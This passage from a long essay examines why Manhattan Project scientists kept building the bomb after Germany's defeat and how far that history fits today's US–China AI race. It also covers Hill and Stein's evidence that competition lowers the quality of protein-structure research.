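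The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, answered in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the country was probably in a race, and by June he was telling them that it had been in one early on. In late November Samuel Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. He was the scientific leader of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories. Groves was fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, after the Allies had seized the German materials and captured the scientists.

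Groves's caution was reasonable, because being wrong about Germany could have been catastrophic, while an unnecessary American bomb cost money. But the same argument would have justified almost any amount of further work, since no intelligence report can prove that a secret project does not exist. Groves also benefited from the uncertainty, because it kept people working. The Alsos findings did not go to the scientists at Los Alamos, although most of them came to understand roughly what Alsos had found.

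For the people in charge, the purpose had never been only to deter Germany. In May 1943 the project's Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb, and most members favoured a Japanese fleet. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, also cites a memorandum that Groves wrote on 27 March 1945 about a talk with the Undersecretary of War. They agreed that Germany's defeat would remove the "race element" but not the need to go ahead. Groves added that flinching from using the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Because he wrote this at the time and not for the public, it is better evidence than most of what the scientists said later.

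Goudsmit told an officer whom Groves had assigned to him that the Americans would not have to use their bomb now. The officer replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it".

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation at the start of 1944. He had begun work on a bomb in Liverpool after Germany overran Poland, because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. He left in December 1944, and most accounts call him the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds.

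Rotblat did not tell the story publicly until *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from that article published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, talked to him about an arms race after the war. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home.

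When Rotblat tried to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had visited somebody in Santa Fe, but the agents had invented conversations and given them dates that he could show were false. The intelligence chief accepted this but still forbade him to tell anybody why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. His colleagues therefore never learned that he had stopped because the race was over, and they could not discuss whether he was right.

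In conversations before he resigned and long afterwards, Rotblat heard several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether the calculations were right and meant to join the debate about using the bomb once they had tested it. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they acted alone. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide what happened to their work. His list is useful, but he gave no numbers, and he was explaining why other people had not done what he did.

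Rotblat's 1985 article is also an incomplete account of his departure. He wrote that he had left out personal matters, but that this did not make them unimportant. His biographer Andrew Brown has filled in some of them. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that Rotblat had refused to become a British citizen and that Groves worried about foreigners who might carry secrets home. In Brown's account, James Chadwick, who headed the British delegation, wanted to avoid a quarrel with Groves and had reason to remove anyone who was not a British citizen. On this view, Rotblat was partly pushed out. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick saw great advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where few people knew as much about cyclotrons as he did. Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than the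 1985 account but "no less noble". The abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that papers in Rotblat's archive contradict parts of what he wrote.

Rotblat's accounts of Groves's remark varied. In 1985 he gave the gist and said the exact words might have been different. In another interview, which Lamperti quotes, he said he still remembered the words, and that Groves had called subduing the Russians "the whole purpose" of the project. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, he described it as one purpose among others, a much less startling thing for a general to say. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, so the news about Germany more likely prompted him to leave.

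Even the date of that news is uncertain. Rotblat told Sherwin firmly that Chadwick had brought it in October 1944, which surprised Sherwin because Alsos did not reach its conclusion until late November. *Joseph Rotblat*, a summary by the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), dates it to November. October is possible, since the British had been sceptical for almost a year and Chadwick had good access to their intelligence.

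None of this shows that Rotblat misrepresented his moral reasons for leaving. But he also had a missing wife in Europe, a foreign passport and work waiting for him in Liverpool, and most of his colleagues had no such reasons to go. His departure shows that a person could leave, but not how many would have left if leaving had been easier.

### Wilson, Feynman and the people who stayed

Robert Wilson had been brought up among Quakers and had the same doubts as Rotblat about building a bomb at all. He organised a meeting at Los Alamos called "The impact of the gadget on civilization" (the gadget was the bomb). Oppenheimer came and, as Lamperti tells it, argued that the work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to see how terrible the weapon was before it would agree to control it. Wilson was persuaded, though he kept arguing that the bomb should first be demonstrated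 in an uninhabited place, and the news of Hiroshima depressed him badly.

He came to regret staying. "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day", he said, referring to the day Germany surrendered. He could not understand why he hadn't stopped, except that the idea "was not in the air". In an essay commemorating the Trinity test, he wrote that stopping had never occurred to him and that, as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised it then.

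Wilson's later statement that nobody thought of stopping is hard to reconcile with the meeting he had called to discuss what the bomb meant, where Oppenheimer told people why they should go on without Germany as an enemy. Perhaps that discussion settled the matter, so nobody thought to reopen it in May 1945. Or perhaps Wilson accurately remembered his own state of mind in May but forgot the earlier discussion. Either way, his statement should not be read as a record of everything people had thought.

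Richard Feynman, a young theorist at Los Alamos, gave a similar explanation. Byers reports that shortly before his death, Feynman told the BBC he had forgotten to think about why he joined in the race against time. The computer designer Danny Hillis, who worked with Feynman in the 1980s, passed on a fuller version in Web of Stories' *The Manhattan Project and its influence on scientists*. Hillis said the scientists were so caught up in the technical excitement, and so close to making the bomb work, that it didn't occur to them to stop when Germany surrendered. After the war, he said, Feynman would look at people building a bridge and wonder why they bothered, since somebody would soon destroy it. Hillis recorded this in 2016, nearly thirty years after Feynman's death.

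Wilson and Feynman both describe being absorbed in their work. Each had a hard problem to solve by a deadline, and the deadline remained after Germany was no longer a rival. If they were right, the urgency created by a perceived race can continue without it. By then, the project had other reasons to hurry: a delivery schedule for plutonium, a planned test, and an invasion of Japan that the Allies expected to begin on 1 November.

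But guilt may have shaped these memories. A man who regrets his work may find it easier to say that he never thought about stopping than that he thought about it and carried on. People without regrets remembered their reasons differently. Walter Kauzmann, a chemist who worked on the explosives, told Moseley fifty years later that he had no doubt they had done right. Val Fitch, who had lost friends in the war and knew men fighting in the Pacific, recalled that his one thought after the Trinity explosion was that the war would soon be over. A scientist who wanted to end the war with Japan still had a reason to keep working after Germany surrendered.

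Fitch was also an enlisted soldier. The Army had sent many young technicians and scientists to Los Alamos in uniform, and Reynolds was there under Navy orders. They could not resign in May 1945. The civilians were freer, but Rotblat's case shows that they needed permission to leave and might come under suspicion. Any psychological explanation of why the work went on must first exclude the many people who could not leave.

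Loyalty to Oppenheimer may have kept others at Los Alamos. He had fought Groves for the right to discuss the work freely across the laboratory, and the staff admired him for it. Charles Thorpe and Steven Shapin argue in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* that lines of authority at Los Alamos were unclear and contested, and that Oppenheimer's charisma helped to hold the laboratory together. He came to stand for the open, collegial laboratory that the scientists wanted to belong to. This helped to keep the project going at Wilson's meeting, where the scientists could raise their doubts with him and he listened before giving the best speech of the meeting.

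### Chicago and the Franck Report

By 1944 the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which had designed the first reactors, had solved most of its main problems. Byers writes that the pace there was slower and that people began to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war. The younger scientists organised seminars although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. Older colleagues, including Leo Szilard and James Franck, were already considering the same questions.

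On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven under Franck sent Stimson a report advising against an early, unannounced attack on Japan. The committee argued that such an attack would deprive the United States of public support around the world, start an arms race and make it harder to reach an international agreement to control the weapon. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place. Compton forwarded the report with a covering note that, in Byers's view, he wrote to weaken the report's effect. A panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, answered within days that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

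Chicago's scientists may have reflected because they had time, while those at Los Alamos may not have because they were busy. The timing fits this explanation, since the discussion in Chicago grew as the work there slackened. People at both laboratories had begun with the same fear of Germany and belonged to the same project.

Yet the two laboratories differed in other ways that could have produced the same result. Szilard had been thinking about the politics of atomic weapons since before the war and would probably have written memoranda however busy he was. Chicago's researchers worked in a large city, while those at Los Alamos lived behind a fence with the people they worked for. Nuclear power after the war was a natural subject for Chicago's reactor designers. The Franck group wrote its report soon after Compton told his senior staff that a government committee was considering the bomb,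 so it had a reason to write then as well as the time. Leadership may have mattered in July, when Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Teller later wrote that Oppenheimer had talked him out of passing it around at Los Alamos.

The Los Alamos scientists also had some time to reflect, and their workload alone did not determine what they talked about. They held Wilson's meeting in the middle of the rush to finish the bomb. According to Rotblat, twenty or more of them met on some evenings to talk about politics, including what to do with Germany after the war, though they usually avoided the bomb.

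The Chicago scientists also didn't leave the project, as Wilson later wished he had. The Franck Report urged the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack, but it did not call for work on the bomb to stop. By June 1945 Chicago could hardly have stopped the project anyway, since the remaining work was elsewhere. The contrast between Chicago and Los Alamos is therefore evidence that a slower pace makes room for organised discussion, but it provides little evidence about whether people with more free time would have left.

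A better comparison would be between people in the same laboratory. If workload was the main cause, the Chicago scientists who still had pressing tasks should have stayed away from the seminars, and the people who came to Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos should have been those with less to do. Attendance lists could help test this, if any survive. Rotblat was measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, a useful job but not closely tied to the frantic work on explosives, and he had time in the mornings to talk to Bohr.

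### After Japan surrendered

The reasons for working on the bomb ended at different times. The fear of Germany faded during 1944 and had no basis after the German surrender on 8 May 1945. The Trinity test on 16 July should have satisfied curiosity about whether the bomb would work. The war with Japan ended in mid-August. If one of these reasons had kept most people working, they should have left when it no longer applied.

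Hardly anybody left in May or July. Many left after August, and by October the staff had fallen from about 3,000 to about 1,000. The timing counts against curiosity as the main reason the work went on, although only three weeks passed between the test and Hiroshima, and the staff spent much of that time preparing the bomb for Nagasaki. The war with Japan fits the timing better. But people also had other reasons to leave once the war ended. Universities reopened and offered good salaries, families were tired of living in mud and temporary huts, and nobody had a wartime obligation to stay.

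Scientists who had been absorbed in the work became politically active almost as soon as the bomb was no longer secret. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* recounts that many formed groups to campaign for international control of atomic energy, and that these groups later joined to become the Federation of American Scientists. The deadline may have kept their minds off the consequences until then, but the timing is equally consistent with their having been forbidden to discuss the bomb.

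The laboratory did not close after the war. Norris Bradbury, who took over from Oppenheimer, told the senior staff in October 1945 that the country must never be in the position of claiming to have a weapon it didn't have. By the following spring, Los Alamos was directing the technical side of new bomb tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, although no other country had an atomic bomb.

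## How far the comparison between Los Alamos and AI holds

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government deciding that it needed a new technology quickly and getting it. People who want a national AI effort often cite it for that reason, while people who fear one point out that the project began as a race with Germany and ended in an arms race with the Soviet Union. Both groups are relying on a comparison that holds only in part.

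### Who makes the comparison

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024). The commission's twelve members approved the report unanimously. They proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI equipment, which is the highest priority in the system that makes American suppliers fill defence orders first. The plan relies on contracts and does not propose gathering the researchers in one place under one director, so it resembles the wartime research office more than Los Alamos.

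A year later President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It required the Energy Department to build a computing platform around the government's scientific data and use it on at least twenty problems, in fields from nuclear fusion to biotechnology. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale to the Apollo programme. But the Manhattan Project had one problem and almost unlimited money, while the order depends on money that Congress has to provide and covers a list of problems that the department must revise every year.

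Companies have used the comparison to ask for funds. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a report in *The New Yorker* that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

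Critics use the same history as a warning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, who recalled the fear that the first test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Some people both promote the race and warn about it, and the two positions are compatible. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning he made that same year with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

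Richard Feynman recommended Los Alamos as a model for an AI company, Thinking Machines Corporation. Danny Hillis, a doctoral student at MIT, helped found the company in May 1983. Its computer, the Connection Machine, had thousands of small processors working together. *Final Report*, a history of the company from an MIT course, quotes Hillis's hope that people would someday build "a thinking machine". Feynman arrived the day after the founders incorporated the company. Hillis told Web of Stories in 2016 that Feynman wanted to "set this place up like Los Alamos", with group leaders and seminars, and that for a time they explicitly did so.

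Feynman brought Los Alamos's way of organising work to Thinking Machines, but the company had neither the war nor the laboratory's guaranteed customer. Hillis recalled in the interview that a rule required each Energy Department laboratory to have a different kind of supercomputer, so the company could sell the department only one. Its government and foreign sales dried up, and the founders had to sell the company.

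### The product and the customer

Los Alamos had to make a bomb that exploded, and the Trinity test showed immediately whether implosion worked, but AGI has no such test. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people at everything would meet the first half of this definition but not the second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that many people expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it already exists.

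American officials have also disagreed about what winning would mean. According to Transformer, senior officials under President Biden believed that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, so they restricted sales of advanced chips to China. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and on that view it makes sense to sell chips abroad.

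A vague goal makes it harder to abandon a bad approach. Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun within months of a single measurement because everybody agreed on what the gun had to do. Researchers who disagree about what AGI requires can each keep believing that their own work leads to it. For example, several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, while the dominant view in Silicon Valley is that larger language models trained with more computing power will lead to AGI.

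The Army was the only customer for the bomb. AI companies sell to the public, to other businesses and to governments, and they raise money from investors, so they have reasons to hurry unrelated to a foreign enemy. Nobody can redirect all the companies at once. When the gun failed, Oppenheimer moved its staff to implosion, but when one AI company's method fails, its researchers don't all move to the company with a better one. The commission's proposed contracts would do little to change this, because they would make the government a large customer of several competing companies.

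The original reason for hurry at Los Alamos ended on a clear date, when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but AI may never have such a date. Writers at Lawfare object that the word "race" implies a finish line, while military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Companies start work on the next model before customers have got used to the last. The nearest equivalent to the surrender would probably be an agreement to stop that each side could verify. Even a clear date might achieve little, though, since work at Los Alamos continued after Germany surrendered.

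### Secrecy, leaving and money

Los Alamos scientists lived behind a fence, and Joseph Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. AI companies hide many of their methods, but they advertise their models, and their employees can criticise the race in public, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It notes that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

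A national project would probably bring more secrecy. Katzke and Futerman think strict security could deter good researchers, and that gathering the work in a few places would make it easier to attack. Strict security might also fail to keep the secrets, since Soviet spies got key information out of the Manhattan Project.

AI researchers can resign without military permission, so their decision to stay is better evidence of what they want than it was at Los Alamos, where many of the staff were soldiers. But resigning can also intensify competition. Rotblat's departure removed one physicist from the bomb project, whereas some of the researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them founded Anthropic, which is now one of its main competitors.

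Many AI employees own shares in their companies, a financial stake that nobody at Los Alamos could have in the bomb. The founders of Thinking Machines were already issuing stock when Feynman arrived, as Hillis recalls in an essay excerpted in *Richard Feynman and The Connection Machine*. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts its size at over $1.5 billion. The fund doesn't show that he was insincere, because somebody who really expected an AI race would invest in it, but he now stands to lose money if the race slows down. Rotblat listed curiosity and fear for their careers among his colleagues' reasons for staying at Los Alamos, but he did not mention personal wealth that depended on the work continuing.

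### How many rivals, and what people know about them

Scientists at Los Alamos feared one rival. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and thinks nobody is meaningfully regulating either. If Chinese AI disappeared, the American companies would still compete with one another.

More rivals make stopping harder. Suppose a company would pause if all its rivals did, and it thinks each is 80 percent likely to agree. The chance of a pause is 80 percent with one rival but 41 percent with four, if they decide independently. Real companies watch each other, so the true figure could be higher if one company's pause reassures the rest, or lower if each waits for another to go first.

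AI companies know much more about their rivals' work than General Groves knew about Germany's. An American researcher can use a Chinese model on the day of its release and see how good it is. But she can't see unreleased models, and she can't learn what the Chinese government intends by using a released one.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished an actual race from talk of one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reports their argument that both carry risks. People who think they are in a fierce competition may treat ethical objections as obstacles and stop talking to researchers on the other side, even if the other side isn't racing.

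Talk of an AI race could also push China into one it had not joined, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

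In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the contest over superintelligence a dangerous fiction. He wrote that the story that China is racing to build it and dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that American companies are racing one another, and in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* he contrasts their pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

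The best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is what the Chinese government has published and funded. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, as something to "explore". China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project would need. Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu, one of the best known, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. These details come from a Transformer article based on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not independent support for his view.

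Critics of the race story also point to who benefits from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* accuses prominent promoters of using the threat of Chinese dominance to push policies that favour their own investments. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the government's AI plan, and cited it as a reason to loosen copyright rules, among other things. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race story as a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

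People who think the contest is real can answer that public plans prove little, since America's published plans in 1943 didn't mention an atomic bomb. They can also explain China's low spending by a shortage of chips. At a Johns Hopkins University debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that money had "never been the problem" but that bans on advanced chips were. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, criticizes the race story, but she similarly told Transformer that Chinese companies would be unwise to bet everything on scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, their strategy could change when they get more chips. Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, calls total computing power the key factor in the competition. The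 heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI.

The best evidence for an AI race between the United States and China is how close their models are. ChinaTalk and Dario Amodei both put the gap in 2026 at about a year or less. The Chinese government could decide to pursue superintelligence before American companies could build a much longer lead. The case for a race is stronger here than it was at Los Alamos, because Germany had no serious bomb project by 1943, while Chinese companies have good models that anyone can try.

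The gap between American and Chinese AI companies is weaker evidence about who might reach superintelligence first, because Chinese companies stay close partly by following American work and may find it hard to overtake the American companies. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too.

There is strong evidence of a close commercial contest that includes Chinese companies, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first, although a secret effort or a change of policy is possible. The commission's proposal to race to AGI depends heavily on the second claim. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that commission members called the US and China "neck and neck", but they meant critical technologies in general, with the lead varying from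 one to another.

### The Manhattan Trap

Even a real rival may not be a good reason to race. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes a situation where many people are building AI very fast from one where going fast is each one's best selfish strategy. Katzke and Futerman examine whether racing is in a government's interest. They grant the two main assumptions of people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing is a terrible idea.

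A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the US project before it was finished. This danger would not arise if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the project's energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might also hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would have to be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

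The winner might also lose control of what it had built. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, and that would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. If they did learn to control it, the few people in charge would have as large an advantage over their own country as over China, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

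Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and Chinese governments are in a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that both hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. The table below shows the points they use to illustrate this, with the United States first in each pair and China second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

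The pairs follow their description. Their table swaps the two unequal pairs. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 10p points from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so on these numbers the United States needs very little trust in China. But this result depends on giving winning alone only 2 points. If winning alone were worth 9, the United States would have to think China more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the United States could control superintelligence and would use it well will choose a high number, so the disagreement is mostly about how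 bad winning alone would be.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a government could rationally race if there were no agreement. In their example, America believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it with equally bad results, so America builds it. An agreement that cut the second risk below 10 percent would reverse the choice, so their proposal depends on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

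Some people are optimistic that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because they expect it to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation is doubtful when the companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell chatbots. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which inspectors could hardly track. The argument also has little relevance to companies, because a company that falls behind loses customers but does not have to fear invasion.

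### Which lessons carry over

Los Alamos is poor evidence that a government could get AGI by paying enough for it. The project had a product that everybody could recognise and a single authority that could move people from a failed design to a better one. A chief executive can similarly reassign people inside one company, but nobody can do that across a field in which competitors hide their failures. Government money might still speed up particular kinds of AI research, and the record of the wartime research office is better evidence for that.

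The comparison holds better for the scientists' mistake about Germany. They relied on their superiors for news of the enemy, and Groves benefited from their uncertainty. AI researchers can judge a rival's models for themselves, but they still learn about the rival's intentions largely from officials and executives, some of whom benefit from the researchers' fear.

The comparison also holds, with some caution, for the failure to stop in May 1945. Many people at Los Alamos could not leave, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what free employees would do. But AI companies have several rivals, paying customers and shareholders, all of which would still give them reasons to continue if the contest with China ended. Anthropic's delay in 2026 shows that a company can pause for a while even as that contest continues. Robert Wilson regretted that stopping had not occurred to him when Germany surrendered.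 AI researchers are unlikely to see an event as clear as a surrender, so those who want to avoid his regret would have to decide in advance what would end their reason to hurry.

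## Whether rivals make researchers less careful

Long before anyone raced to build AI, scientists worried that rivalry would make people careless. Hill and Stein cite Charles Darwin's complaint that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

Complaints like Darwin's are hard to test because in most sciences nobody can measure how well a researcher did her work separately from how important her result is. Work on protein structures is an exception, and Hill and Stein's study of it is the best field evidence on whether rivals make researchers careless.

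### Why a scientist would hurry

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist weighs the gain from more work against the risk that somebody else publishes first. She can't see whether she has a rival or how far along the rival is. She publishes earlier if a rival is more likely, if second place earns much less than first, or if rivals tend to start at about the same time, because each extra month then carries more risk.

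How much she hurries therefore depends on how large she thinks the penalty for losing is. Suppose that publishing a structure after six months guarantees she is first and earns 80 citations, while publishing after twelve months earns 100 if she is still first. With the measured penalty for losing, 21 percent of the citations, she should wait unless her chance of losing by waiting is above 95 percent. With the 59 percent penalty that biologists expected, she should hurry if that chance is above 34 percent.

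In another survey, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely it was that another team was working on a very similar project. The average answer was 57 percent for a project that would appear in a middling journal and 72 percent for one that would appear in a leading journal. If such a rival has an even chance of finishing first, the scientist's chance of losing is about 29 percent on the ordinary project and 36 percent on the important one. She would rush only the important project if losing carried the penalty she fears, and neither project if it carried the measured penalty.

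The figures of 80 and 100 citations are invented, and a scientist looking for a job may care more about missing a top journal than about citations. But the example shows how an exaggerated fear of losing could cause much of the haste.

### Haste and quality in protein structures

To estimate how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, Hill and Stein used software to predict how many citations the structure would receive. The predictions were based on facts a scientist could know in advance, such as the kind of protein, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They explained about 18 percent of the variation in citations, so they are only a rough guide to how promising scientists thought each protein was.

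They assessed each structure's quality by combining three measures that the Protein Data Bank calculates or checks itself. Resolution is the size of the smallest detail that the experimental data reveal. R-free shows how well the proposed structure fits the tenth of the data that the scientist had set aside. The third measure counts the places where the protein's chain bends at an angle that real proteins rarely take. None of the three measures how interesting a structure is.

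The gaps of over two months in speed and 0.7 standard deviations in quality are between proteins at the 90th percentile of promise and those at the 10th. If quality follows a bell curve, a quality drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile. The measured time runs only from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. It leaves out growing the crystals, which is often the slowest step and one where rushing can do lasting damage.

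Individual scientists did worse work on their more promising proteins than on their other ones, which suggests that the quality gap isn't simply due to careless scientists preferring famous proteins. In the same comparison, the difference in speed was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. Larger proteins are harder to solve, but accounting for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.

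Comparing other scientists with the structural genomics groups, which care less about being first, gives a smaller and more credible estimate. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more among the other scientists, so competition would account for a little over half of the original gap. By the same comparison, competition led scientists to finish promising structures more than four months sooner. On the least promising proteins, the quality of work was about the same for both.

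Hill and Stein think 0.4 is probably too low, because the structural genomics groups publish some of their structures and so may compete a little themselves. It could also be too high, because those groups worked on smaller proteins and listed nearly twice as many people on each structure, and large teams may cope better with difficult proteins.

A more direct test gives weaker support. Structures that were in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the races they fear, and that actual races are a poor measure of that fear. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, but they are no more complex on the available measures. Their structures were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a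 race and about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This quality gap is large for such a small difference in races, so either scientists worried much more about competition over human proteins than the number of races suggests, or something else about these proteins lowered the quality.

The survey experiment avoids this difficulty, because Hill and Stein told the respondents how much competition to expect. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project on which the chance of a rival was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Those told to expect little competition said they would take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those told to expect a lot. The biologists also marked which of six tasks they would do before submitting the paper, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the code. Strong competition lowered their average score on these tasks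 by only 3.4 percent, but it lowered the scores for repeating experiments and running extra ones by 5 to 10 percent.

So the biologists expected to save a third of the time while keeping nearly all the checks. Some may have planned to work longer hours or put other projects aside. Others may not have wanted to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip a check. Hill and Stein asked scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, the same questions and received 8,237 answers in all. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the score for checks in nearly all of them. But only about 8 percent of the scientists they contacted replied, and people who had lost a race may have been more willing to answer.

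### What the haste cost

A rough structure is often enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug requires more detail. By one common standard, about 35 percent of the structures produced by scientists outside the structural genomics groups had too low a resolution for drug design.

Other scientists can improve rough work later, but how much effort this takes depends on the kind of work. In 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed and covered only 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But a scientist who wants a sharper protein structure usually has to grow new crystals and start again.

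In the Protein Data Bank, later structures recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on these repeat structures since the archive opened in 1971, at about $120,000 each. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. They present the estimate as an order of magnitude, and it may well be too high. It attributes all the repeats to racing, though scientists would have wanted to redo some structures anyway as their equipment improved. It also doesn't subtract the benefit of having a rough structure several months sooner.

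Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented much of this rushing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone. Growing crystals is the uncertain step, so it helps to have several teams trying. The team that succeeded could then work out the structure without hurrying. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. Some journals now try to reduce the harm of losing a race by promising not to penalise a paper because a rival published something similar a little earlier.

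### Laboratory games with a rival

In *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave people the same task with and without a rival, which nobody can do with real proteins. Players collected data and then guessed the answer to a question. More data made the guess more reliable but took time.

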